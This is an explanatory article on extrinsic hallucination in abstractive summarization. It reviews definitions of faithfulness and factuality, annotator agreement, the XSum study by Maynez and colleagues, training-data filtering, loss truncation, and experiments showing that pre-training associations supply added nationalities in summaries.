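# Extrinsic hallucination in summarization: plausible additions absent from the source

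## What it means for a summary to add something

In automatic summarization, an extrinsic hallucination is a detail in a summary that the source document neither states nor implies. It may be a year, a first name, a family relation or a diagnosis. The problem arises in abstractive summarization, where a program writes its own sentences instead of copying sentences from the document. Most such programs are now language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text, and material from those collections can end up in the summary. Some of the added details are true, some are reasonable guesses and some are inventions, and a person who reads only the summary cannot tell which.

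The word "hallucination" came to text generation from computer vision, where it first had a favourable sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work on sharpening low-resolution images and filling in their missing parts, where the aim is to invent plausible detail. In a summary, invented detail is usually a fault, though how serious depends on what the program added and who will rely on it.

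### Two questions about one sentence

Ji and colleagues use a short passage about vaccines as an example. According to the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. To make it, scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA, identified possible vaccines and ran successful trials. The passage also says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready "this year", although trials have begun. Here are four sentences a summarizer might write about it.

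| Summary sentence | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA first approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Yes: a paraphrase | Yes |
| In 2018 no Ebola vaccine had FDA approval. | Yes: it follows from "first" and "2019" | Yes |
| Merck makes the approved vaccine. | No | Yes |
| The approved vaccine takes three doses. | No | No: it takes one |

A summary sentence is *faithful* if the source supports it and *factual* if it is true in the world, so it can be either one without the other. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, in which case "factual" means the same as "faithful".

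The vaccine passage shows why faithfulness should be distinguished from accuracy. It mentions Ebola's DNA, but the virus's genetic material is RNA. A summary that repeats this error is faithful to the source even though it is wrong. Changing "DNA" to "RNA" would make the summary accurate but unfaithful, so a program that checks summaries only against their sources should flag the correction.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, introduced the standard names for two kinds of unfaithful content. An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents or wrongly combines material from the source. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014" is an example, because the passage gives 2014 as the year of an outbreak. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds material that is neither in the source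 nor inferable from it. Merck and the three doses are both extrinsic, although one is true and the other false. "Extrinsic" refers to where content comes from, so a reader who takes it to mean "false" will misread most of the research on the subject.

A *factual hallucination* is content that the source does not support but that is true in the world, such as the sentence about Merck. Researchers have long disagreed about whether summarizers should be allowed to add such sentences. Maynez and colleagues favour allowing them where they improve the summary. They argue that people who write summaries draw on what they already know, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game as well as the events of the match. Ji and colleagues grant that a true addition can make a text more informative, but they observe that most researchers remain wary because nobody can verify the addition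 from the source. A reader who wants to know whether Merck really makes the vaccine has to look elsewhere, and there would be little point in a summary if readers had to do that for every sentence.

The two sets of definitions differ in borderline cases. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and their example is a summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021. But "2021" appears nowhere in the passage, so a test based on where the content came from would seem to make it extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues count "former London mayor", said of the politician Sadiq Khan, as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it, which is a weaker condition than contradiction. The two definitions mostly agree on plausible details that the source neither states nor contradicts.

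*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic hallucination" differently, to mean output that is inconsistent with a model's training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopt its benchmark for this kind of hallucination. The sense that matters for summaries is the older one, in which output is checked against the source document.

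### Entailment, and what falls outside it

The discussion so far depends on the word "inferable". Language researchers usually define it using *entailment*, where one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two collections of sentence pairs established how the field applies entailment in practice, and both are less strict than this definition.

The earlier one is a benchmark by Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, which opens PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They define a text as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given ordinary understanding of the language and common background knowledge. They told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican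 cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could in theory have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as entailed, as almost any reader would.

The later collection has three labels instead of a yes or no. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph without the photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered these models:

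- "There are animals outdoors" is *entailment*.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is *neutral*.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is *contradiction*.

The neutral caption describes the dogs as puppies and adds a stick. Both changes suit the scene, but the original caption establishes neither. In effect, Bowman and colleagues were paying people to write plausible additions.

Let D be the source and s a sentence of the summary. D entails s (D ⊨ s) if s must be true whenever D is true, and D contradicts s (D ⊨ ¬s) if s must be false whenever D is true. If neither holds, s is neutral. An extrinsic addition is normally neutral because the source doesn't settle whether it is true. The label doesn't depend on whether s is true in the world, so "Merck makes the approved vaccine" and "The approved vaccine takes three doses" get the same one.

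An addition can fall outside the neutral class in two ways. First, it can conflict with the source. One system that Maynez and colleagues examined turned the politician Zac Goldsmith into "Nigel Goldsmith". They count this as extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article, but a strict reader could call it a contradiction. Second, the annotator can count background knowledge as part of D, in which case a true addition may become an entailment. The second causes much more trouble, because both collections permit some knowledge of the world and neither specifies how much. Most people know that dogs are animals, but far fewer know who makes the Ebola vaccine, and an annotator who does know may not notice using that knowledge.

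### What a reader needs and what a reader adds

Readers have to draw some unstated conclusions just to follow a text. The second sentence of the vaccine passage is about producing "the vaccine", which a reader has to recognize as the Ebola vaccine from the sentence before. Bowman and colleagues discuss a similar pair, "A tourist visited New York" and "A tourist visited the city". The first sentence entails the second if "the city" is New York, whereas the pair is neutral if it could be any city. The wording alone doesn't establish which city is meant, but a reader who finds both sentences in one story and doesn't connect them has failed to understand the story. A summary that spells out such a link, by writing "the Ebola vaccine", adds words but no new information.

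The remark about COVID-19 includes the phrase "this year", but the passage is undated. Anyone who remembers the pandemic will guess 2020, and with good reason, since trials were under way then and most people did not yet have a vaccine. A summarizer that writes "2020" is still adding something, because the source does not entail the year and readers can understand the passage without it.

A summary might make explicit at least three things: what the source entails, what a reader must infer to make sense of it, and what a reader merely adds. The last two are hard to tell apart because writers and speakers leave out what they expect their audience to know. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice, under whose maxim of quantity speakers should be informative enough for the purpose and no more so.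 Two parents, for example, do not tell each other whose child they are discussing, so an outsider who summarizes their conversation may have to guess.

Summaries can add different kinds of information, as three real examples show. A BBC article about the London mayoral election doesn't give the year, only that the current mayor will step down "next year", but the journalist's own summary and a language model's summary both correctly add "2016". In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a summary in which Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times, where the source mentions only green jackets, which are given to the winner. They use a separate label, Out-Dependent, for sentences that need this kind of outside knowledge. In a chat that Ramprasad and colleagues print, Greg and Betsy argue over who can collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's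 summary calls Johnny their son, which neither of them states.

Somebody can look up the answer for "2016" and the Masters, but not for Johnny. The chat comes from a dataset of conversations that linguists invented, so the question "is it true?" has no answer beyond what the lines make likely.

### Measuring whether annotators agree

Because labels depend heavily on how far a reader may go beyond the text, researchers ask several people to label the same summaries and measure how often the labels match. A plain percentage is a poor measure of agreement. Artstein, in a chapter on annotation, gives the example of searching for passages about gene renaming in a text of some 19,000 words and punctuation marks, only about 200 of which belong to such passages. If two annotators each mark 200 with no overlap, they still agree on about 98% of the text, all of which neither marked.

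*Kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Aₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, Aₑ:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 sentence pairs, each answers "entailed" for 50 of them, and they agree on 80. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said "entailed" for about 25 pairs and both have said "not entailed" for about 25 others, so Aₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the 2005 benchmark, the annotators similarly agreed on about 80% of the pairs, and the organizers reported a kappa of 0.6. For the gene annotators, kappa is just below zero.

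The version above is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators. Fleiss's kappa handles larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, that is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60 again, apart from a small correction for sample size. Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that a split between entailment and neutral counts less than one between entailment and contradiction. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that such weighted measures may suit many annotation tasks better, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

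Annotators agree least on the neutral label in the caption data. Over the pairs with five labels each, Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. They think their large and uneven pool of annotators probably lowered the scores, but that would not obviously explain the gap between the labels. In one pair, the first caption describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the second calls her a happy woman in a fairy costume. The second caption adds little more than the word "fairy", yet three people labeled it neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

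Disputed pairs of this kind can be removed before any program is tested on them. The PASCAL benchmark excluded every pair on which its two judges differed, and then a further 13% or so that looked controversial, about a third of the original material in all. This was a sensible way to get a clean test, but a program could do very well on such a test without handling any doubtful inferences.

Studies of hallucination often don't report how well their annotators agreed. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations from 2019 to 2024 and found no agreement figure in 27 of them. Only two reported low agreement, and the reviewers suspect that other teams withheld poor figures. They would prefer that teams publish them, since even careful annotators can disagree when a text is ambiguous or relies on unstated assumptions.

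## One-sentence BBC summaries: the first large count of additions

Maynez and colleagues took their articles from XSum, a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata at the University of Edinburgh had built two years earlier for a different purpose, described in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). Programs could do well on the news datasets of the time by copying, since the first few sentences of an article from CNN, the Daily Mail or the New York Times already made a summary that was hard to beat. The Edinburgh team wanted a task that forced a program to write its own sentence in answer to the question "What is the article about?" Articles on the BBC's website often open with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. The team collected 226,711 such articles from 2010 to 2017, removed each opening sentence to use as the summary, and kept the remaining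 text, about 430 words on average, as the source.

About 36% of the words in these summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail and 23% for the New York Times. Narayan and colleagues took this as evidence that the BBC summaries are more abstractive, and many of the new words are surely paraphrases. But a word can also be new because it adds a fact missing from the rest of the article, and a count of new words does not distinguish added facts from paraphrases.

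An opening sentence is likely to carry such facts because it starts the story by telling the reader who, where and when, and later sentences rely on that. For example, the London election article, saved by News Sniffer as *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, opens with the sentence that became the summary: "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". The next sentence begins "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP said he was 'honoured'", and without the opening a reader would not know who this MP is. His name and party appear again further down, but the year does not.

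Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, measured how often this happens to names. They used a program to find the names of people, places, organizations and the like in the human-written summaries, then looked for each name in the source. In XSum they found 79% of the names, so about one name in five in the BBC summaries has no match in the source. They found 91% in Newsroom, another news collection, and over 96% in a combined set of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The true rate of added detail is higher, because they left out dates and numbers and accepted partial matches.

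### Marking the summaries word by word

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the part of XSum set aside for testing. For each one they had the journalist's sentence and a summary from each of four models, all of which had learned to summarize from XSum:

- PTGEN, a recurrent neural network that can copy words from the source.
- TCONVS2S, the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues had introduced with the dataset.
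- TRANS2S, a Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that began training with random weights.
- BERTS2S, a similar Transformer that began with the weights of BERT, a model that Google had already trained on a large body of general text.

Three annotators, all fluent in English, completed two pilot rounds and then read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its source. They marked every span that the source did not support and labeled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. The percentages below are shares of the 500 summaries from each writer.

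| Writer | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Either | Neither ("faithful") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 63.3 | 19.9 | 75.3 | 24.7 |
| TCONVS2S | 71.5 | 17.7 | 78.5 | 21.5 |
| TRANS2S | 68.1 | 19.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 |
| BERTS2S | 64.1 | 16.9 | 73.1 | 26.9 |
| BBC journalists | 73.1 | 7.4 | 76.9 | 23.1 |

The journalists added unsupported material more often than any of the models, though the difference is statistically significant only for PTGEN and BERTS2S. The models made intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the source, at least twice as often as the journalists did. The journalists' intrinsic error rate of 7.4% may also overstate their mistakes. Maynez and colleagues describe a case in which an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them, and the journalist writes "President Obama". They count this as an intrinsic error, although it is true.

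The "faithful" column includes summaries in which only one or two annotators marked something, or in which all three marked different words. The later truth check covered 1,869 model summaries with at least one marked hallucination, while the percentages in the table imply that only about 1,531 had a word marked by all three annotators. About 340 summaries with a marked passage therefore still count as faithful. At least one annotator thought the source did not support something in 93% of the model summaries, and all three marked the same word in 77%.

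The models' summaries of the Goldsmith article ranged from false to correct. PTGEN called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and described him as mayor. The source mentions UKIP, a rival party, only because Goldsmith hoped to attract its supporters, and the full BBC article, *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, names UKIP's candidate as Peter Whittle. The party's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, which may be where the model got the first name. TCONVS2S called Goldsmith a former mayoral candidate, and TRANS2S said Sadiq Khan had won the nomination. BERTS2S wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which is correct and adds nothing to the source.

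"2016" came from a fifth model, a version of GPT adapted to the task. Its sentence described a bid by Zac Goldwin, a Conservative MP who does not exist, to become Labour's candidate. Maynez and colleagues left this model out of the human evaluation because its automatic scores were poor, so their count does not include the best-known example of a true addition in their study.

Whether "2016" should count as an addition depends on what belongs to the source. A reader who knew that the article appeared in 2015 could work out the year with certainty from the words "next year", and a visitor to the BBC's website would normally see the date at the top of the page. The annotators were right to call the year extrinsic under their rules, but the mismatch arose because XSum's makers left the date out of the source text. The journalist had not gone beyond what readers could see.

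### How many of the additions were false

Maynez and colleagues state in their introduction that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. They base this figure on a second round of annotation, in which three annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 model summaries was true. The annotators could consult the source, Wikipedia and Google. A summary counted as factual only if all three judged it true.

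The published percentages are easy to misread because they are again shares of all 500 summaries. The BERTS2S figure is 6.6%, which Maynez and colleagues at one point describe as the share of its hallucinations that were factual. That share is 10.3%, which is 6.6% divided by the 64.1% of summaries that contained an extrinsic hallucination.

| Model | With an extrinsic addition (% of 500) | With one and judged factual (% of 500) | Factual share of those with an addition |
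|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 63.3 | 2.2 | 3.5% |
| TCONVS2S | 71.5 | 5.0 | 7.0% |
| TRANS2S | 68.1 | 3.4 | 5.0% |
| BERTS2S | 64.1 | 6.6 | 10.3% |
| All four | 66.8 | 4.3 | 6.4% |

Across all four models, 93.6% of the summaries with an extrinsic addition were not judged factual, so the claim holds for the set as a whole. Maynez and colleagues also say that over 90% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were erroneous, which is slightly too high, since the figure for that model is 89.7%.

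The word "erroneous" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A summary that failed to count as factual could have done so for several reasons:

- It was plainly false, like the sentence about the leader of UKIP.
- It contained a true addition and a mistake somewhere else. The annotators judged whole sentences, so a correct "2016" would have earned nothing in a sentence about Zac Goldwin.
- Nobody could check it. Annotators had to find supporting evidence for everything in the summary, and the released data, which Hugging Face's *XSum Hallucination Annotations* describes, has only "yes" and "no" as labels. A detail about a small local event that no web page records would probably have ended up as a "no".
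- It made no sense. TCONVS2S wrote that a coal mine "has collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine". All three annotators found some incoherence in 9.5% of BERTS2S's summaries and 20.3% of PTGEN's.
- The annotators disagreed about it. They rarely did on this question, so this reason probably explains few cases.

The figures indicate that when one of these models added something, the resulting sentence was seldom entirely true. The share of individual additions that were false must be lower, but it can't be calculated from whole-sentence labels. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) judged single names and dates added by a later model and found that about half were true.

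The truth check also left out the journalists' summaries. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these were factual, which seems reasonable for the BBC, but the "over 90%" figure therefore excludes the writers who added the most. If one includes the journalists' summaries and accepts the presumption, about 27% of all the summaries with an extrinsic addition were true.

### Agreement on support and agreement on truth

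The annotators agreed fairly well about what the source supported, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 depending on who wrote the summaries. They agreed much more about what was true, with a kappa between 0.88 and 0.91. People may find it easier to judge whether a sentence is true than whether an article supports it. A good argument for this is that they can usually look up whether a claim is true, but they can't look up how far an inference may go.

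However, the two sets of figures come from different tasks. To judge whether words were supported, annotators chose among three labels for each word and decided where each unsupported passage began and ended. If two annotators both objected to the year in the Goldsmith summary, but one marked "2016" and the other marked "the 2016 London mayoral election", they would disagree about four words while agreeing about the facts. To judge truth, annotators gave one yes-or-no answer per sentence and had no boundaries to mark.

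The material also differed, because the truth check left out the journalists' sentences and every summary without a marked hallucination. Many of the remaining sentences contained gross errors, such as an MP who never existed, and one such error is enough for everyone to reject a sentence, whatever they think of the rest. A fair comparison would ask the same people both questions about the same added details. Without one, the gap is only suggestive, and some of it surely comes from marking boundaries.

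### How training on such references teaches a model to add

A summarization model learns from pairs of a source x and a reference summary y. At each word of the reference, training adjusts the model so that it gives that word a higher probability, given the source and the words so far. The quantity to minimize is the *log loss*:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives "2016" a probability of 1% at the point where the journalist wrote it, that word adds about 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at 50%. The formula has no term for whether the source supports the word, so training raises the probability of "2016", which the source lacks, in the same way as it raises that of "Goldsmith", which the source contains.

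Most of the 204,000 training articles lack something that their reference summary contains. From these examples, the model learns that a BBC summary typically has a place, a year or a full name in certain positions, and it learns to put one there even when the source doesn't supply it. The journalist who wrote "2016" knew the year, whereas a model gives whatever year its training makes likely. This largely explains why the models added material about as often as the journalists but were right much less often.

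Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, argue that log loss makes the problem worse. Log loss has no upper limit, and a model that gives even one reference zero probability incurs an infinite loss, so it has to give some probability to every reference, however odd. They illustrate this by fitting one bell curve to two separate clusters of points, one of good references and one of bad. The curve with the lowest log loss is wide and centred between the clusters. Picking the model's most likely output therefore doesn't fix the problem, because human writers rarely produce anything like it.

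They then looked at real data from Gigaword, a collection of news headlines. They classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained a fact absent from the accompanying text. In one, Microsoft releases software on "Thursday", but the text mentions no day. A trained model's average loss was 34.3 on such headlines, compared with 20.5 on those that the text entails. Headlines with additions were therefore harder to predict on average, and reducing the loss on them meant learning to add details absent from the text, such as the day of the week.

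ROUGE, the usual automatic score, also rewards additions. It measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with the human reference, so a model scores higher when it produces the same addition as the journalist. *Hallucinated but Factual!* tests this directly. It divides XSum's training data into references whose names and other entities all appear in the source and references with at least one that does not, then trains models on 50,000 examples with different proportions of the two. As the share of references with additions rose, ROUGE rose and the share of entities that an automatic classifier judged true fell.

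Mismatched references cannot be the only cause. They do not explain the models' high rate of intrinsic errors, and what a model has learned from other text also affects which names it adds. The XSum rates also do not carry over to other kinds of summary as easily as Maynez and colleagues suggest. They argue that if models hallucinate in one-sentence summaries, they will do so in longer ones, which are harder to write. But the CNN and Daily Mail references contain far fewer names from outside the source, so training on them does much less to encourage added names. The percentages also come from models from 2020 and earlier that learned the task from BBC openings, and current general-purpose language models learn to summarize differently.

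### Removing the references that add

If bad references are to blame, one remedy is to train without them. How many that would remove from XSum depends on the test.

| Test | Share of XSum references that pass |
|---|---|
| No word that three annotators all marked (Maynez and colleagues, 500 references) | 23% |
| Every entity appears in the source (*Hallucinated but Factual!*) | about 25% |
| Automatic consistency scores (*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022)) | 58% |
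| Every name has at least a partial match in the source (Nan and colleagues) | 66% |

Nan and colleagues used the most lenient test and ran the clearest experiment with it. They discarded every XSum pair in which a name in the reference had no match in the source, about a third of the total. They then trained BART, a pre-trained Transformer, once on all the data and once on the filtered data. Filtering reduced the share of names in the model's summaries that were missing from the source from 6.4% to 1.8%, and the ROUGE-1 score hardly changed (45.6 to 45.4). In one example, the source described a coffee study in Italy and the Netherlands. The model trained on all the data compared people there to "those in the UK", although the UK does not appear in the source, while the model trained on the filtered data named no country. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the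 Factual Consistency* (2022) also found higher consistency with filtered data, especially on XSum and on scientific papers.

This is good evidence that the references cause much of the trouble with names, since nothing else about the model changed, but it is weaker evidence about additions in general. Nan and colleagues measured success with the same name-matching rule they had used for filtering, and on test articles that had passed the filter. The rule counts a name of several words as found if any part of it is in the source, so "Nigel Goldsmith" would pass because the source contains "Goldsmith". It ignores dates and numbers, so the Goldsmith reference would stay in the training data with "2016" in it. It also can't detect additions that involve no name, such as a cause or a motive.

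A stricter filter removes more summaries with unsupported additions, but it also leaves fewer training examples. *mFACE* (2022) applied an automatic entailment test, which checks whether a summary follows from its article, to XLSum, a BBC-based collection in 45 languages. Fewer than half of the reference summaries passed in every language except English, Japanese and Nepali. For Scottish Gaelic, filtering would cut the training set from 1,313 examples to 557. A model trained on so few examples may add fewer unsupported details but still write worse summaries.

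Kang and Hashimoto proposed a method that needs no test of support. Their *loss truncation* trains a model normally for a while, then keeps a running record of its losses and skips the examples on which it does worst. Since references with additions tend to have high losses, many of them should drop out. They also prove a guarantee. If one drops a fraction c of the data, the distance between the model's output and human writing (on a scale from 0 to 1) obeys

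distance² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

where KL measures how poorly the model fits the examples that remain. This is informative when c is small. In their headline experiment they set c to 0.6, at which the last two terms alone come to 1.56, more than the squared distance could ever be, so the case for the method rests on its results.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, higher than both the human headlines (3.63) and standard training with beam search, the usual way of choosing an output (3.51). A model can outscore the human headlines because many of them add information that isn't in the article. But Kang and Hashimoto combined truncation with a step that generates many headlines and picks one of the most probable, so truncation may not account for all of the improvement. They also did not count additions.

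Loss truncation barely reduced additions on XSum. *Hallucinated but Factual!* reports that 42.0% of the entities in a standard model's summaries were missing from the source. Skipping the 30% of training examples with the highest loss lowered this to 41.3%, and skipping 70% lowered it to 40.6% but reduced ROUGE-1 by more than two points. (The starting point is far above the 6.4% of Nan and colleagues, whose count left out dates and numbers and used only filtered test articles.) This is likely in part because a high loss shows that the model predicted a summary poorly, which is only loosely related to whether the source supports it. Additions are so common in BBC openings that a model can learn to predict many of them. A year that appears in one election story after another soon has a low loss, and examples like the Goldsmith article then stay in the training data.

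## Changed names in biographies: how models fill gaps from prior knowledge

Filtering the training references does not remove every addition. After Nan and colleagues discarded every BBC pair with an unmatched name, 1.8% of the names in their model's summaries still had no match in the source. Many people now ask general-purpose language models for summaries without training them on such references, and those models add details too.

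Such models can also draw on prior knowledge from *pre-training*, the stage when a model trains on general text before it learns to summarize. During this stage it picks up regularities such as which names go with which countries, and these can supply a detail that the source lacks. This is hard to prove in an ordinary summary, because the same detail might have come from the reference summaries. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) got around this problem in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* by altering the source.

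### Swapping one name for another

They collected the opening paragraphs of more than nine thousand Wikipedia biographies, covering fifteen nationalities. Each paragraph gives the person's full name and nationality. They replaced the name with that of somebody from another country and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged. For each pair of countries, they randomly sampled 400 altered biographies and summarized them with BART and PEGASUS, two pre-trained Transformers that had been trained to summarize on XSum.

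One paragraph is about Antoine Richard, "a former athlete from France" who won several French sprint titles. When the name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph doesn't mention his birth or his parents. A French mother would explain why someone with a Japanese name won French titles, which makes the sentence easier to believe than if BART had added only a Japanese birthplace. In another case, the source described Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, and BART called him one of South Korea's best-known writers.

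These additions depart further from the source than "2016" in the election story, because the biography still gives the original nationality and the model wrote a different one. "South Korea" is absent from the source, and a strict reader would say that it also contradicts it. "Born in Tokyo" is neutral because it is compatible with "athlete from France".

Ladhak and colleagues counted the summaries that mentioned the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the biography. They also tested each model before it was trained to summarize, by giving it the prompt "[Name] is a citizen of" and checking whether it ranked the right country first.

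| Origin of the new name | BART: summaries with the matching nationality | BART: right country from the name alone | PEGASUS: summaries with the matching nationality | PEGASUS: right country from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 35.3% | 1.6% | 15.7% |

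BART added the new nationality to more than a quarter of the biographies with Asian names. PEGASUS did this far less often, which Ladhak and colleagues attribute to the fact that it copies longer stretches of the source, about eight words or word pieces at a time compared with two for BART. However, PEGASUS was also worse at guessing a country from a name, which could also explain the difference.

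The effect of a changed name also depends on the rest of the biography. When an American's biography had a French name, BART described the person as French 5% of the time, compared with 51% for a Japanese person's biography. Ladhak and colleagues do not explain this difference. It may arise because many Americans have French names but few Japanese people do, so a French name gives less reason to doubt that someone is American than that they are Japanese.

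### Where the nationality comes from

The replacement names belong to real people whose Wikipedia pages may well have been in the models' pre-training data. BART might therefore have relied on memorized information about the person and not just on the kind of name. Ladhak and colleagues argue that such memorization would have produced high rates for every region. That argument is not decisive, since the people on some national lists may be much better known than those on others. They also ran a better check, repeating the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The pattern was similar, with rates of 4% for German names and 2% for French ones, but 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese.

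The countries a model could guess well from a name were generally the ones it added most often to summaries. The rank correlation across countries was about 0.8 for both models. African names were a partial exception. BART guessed the country for 35% of them but added it to fewer than 4% of the summaries.

Ladhak and colleagues then trained BART separately on references from CNN and the Daily Mail and on references from the New York Times, both of which contain fewer unsupported details than XSum. The model added wrong nationalities less often, but the correlation with its earlier guesses was even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. So the references affect how often a model adds unsupported details, while pre-training influences which ones.

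Restricting how much of the model could change during summarization training also reduced hallucination. Training only small inserted modules, known as *adapters*, reduced the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7% with little loss in ROUGE. Training only the last layer reduced it to 4.6%, but with a larger loss in ROUGE and more copying. Ladhak and colleagues say the distribution across regions stayed the same, but only its broad shape did. Last-layer training cut the rate by 77% for European names and 57% for Asian names, so the Asian share of the remaining errors grew.

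The name clearly causes the added nationality, because nothing else in the biography changed. Measurements also show that the association between names and nationalities was already present after pre-training. The evidence linking this association to the added nationalities is a correlation over some fifteen countries, though the natural reading is that the association produces them. Nobody knows why the association is strongest for Asian names. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each tied to one country while Swahili is spoken in several, that some groups of names may be easier to recognize by their spelling, or that the training text describes Asian people in stereotyped ways.

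The problem may extend beyond nationality. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) examines how summarizers treat men and women and reports that gender bias, where it occurs, is often linked to hallucinations.

### Why the usual word wins

Each next word depends on the source and on the summary so far, and Bayes's rule splits that dependence into two factors:

p(y | source, text so far) = p(y | text so far) × r(y)

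The first factor is how likely the word y would be if there were no source. The second, r(y), is how much more probable the source becomes if y is the next word. A neural network does not carry out this multiplication, but the equation shows that when the source gives little evidence, so that r(y) is about the same for every candidate, the most probable word is the one most common in such texts.

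Suppose that BART has written "Athlete Naoki Tsukahara was born in" and has to choose the next word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Without the source | r(y) | With the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 40% | 0.875 | 35% |
| Paris | 2% | 7.5 | 15% |
| France | 1% | 10 | 10% |

The French titles in the biography raise the probability of "France" tenfold, but it started so low that "Tokyo" is still more likely. If the biography had said "born in Lyon", r(y) for "Lyon" might have been in the thousands, and the Japanese name would have had little effect.

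This also explains why the additions are plausible. The model fills a gap with whatever usually goes there, and a reader who had to guess would do much the same. Unusual additions would be easier to notice.

Frequent associations can lead current models to wrong answers even when they can recall the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked who was being described. In their example, the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, and the choices are Einstein and Fermi. A model may answer "Einstein" because he and relativity so often appear together. Over 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Many of the errors persisted even when the model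 correctly answered separate questions about the decisive facts.

Hu and colleagues also prove that models favor the more frequent association, but their proof assumes that the prompt's wording doesn't change how strongly the model favors one candidate over the other. This assumes most of what the proof should show, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem. The questions came without a document to consult, so they resemble summarization less closely than the altered biographies do.

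### Subtracting what the model would write anyway

If additions come from words that are likely without the source, a program could mark those words down. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, did this, but only at points where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

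The sum runs over every possible next word. Entropy is near zero when one word has almost all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more words.

They first checked whether entropy is higher where unsupported content begins, using the 500 BBC references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Average entropy was 3.11 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words in one model, and 4.20 and 3.81 in the other. (These figures come from their appendix. The main text swaps the two models' values and gives 3.69 instead of 3.81.) In the rest of an unsupported passage, entropy fell back to about the level of supported text. This makes sense, because "Japan" is easy to predict once a model has generated "Tokyo".

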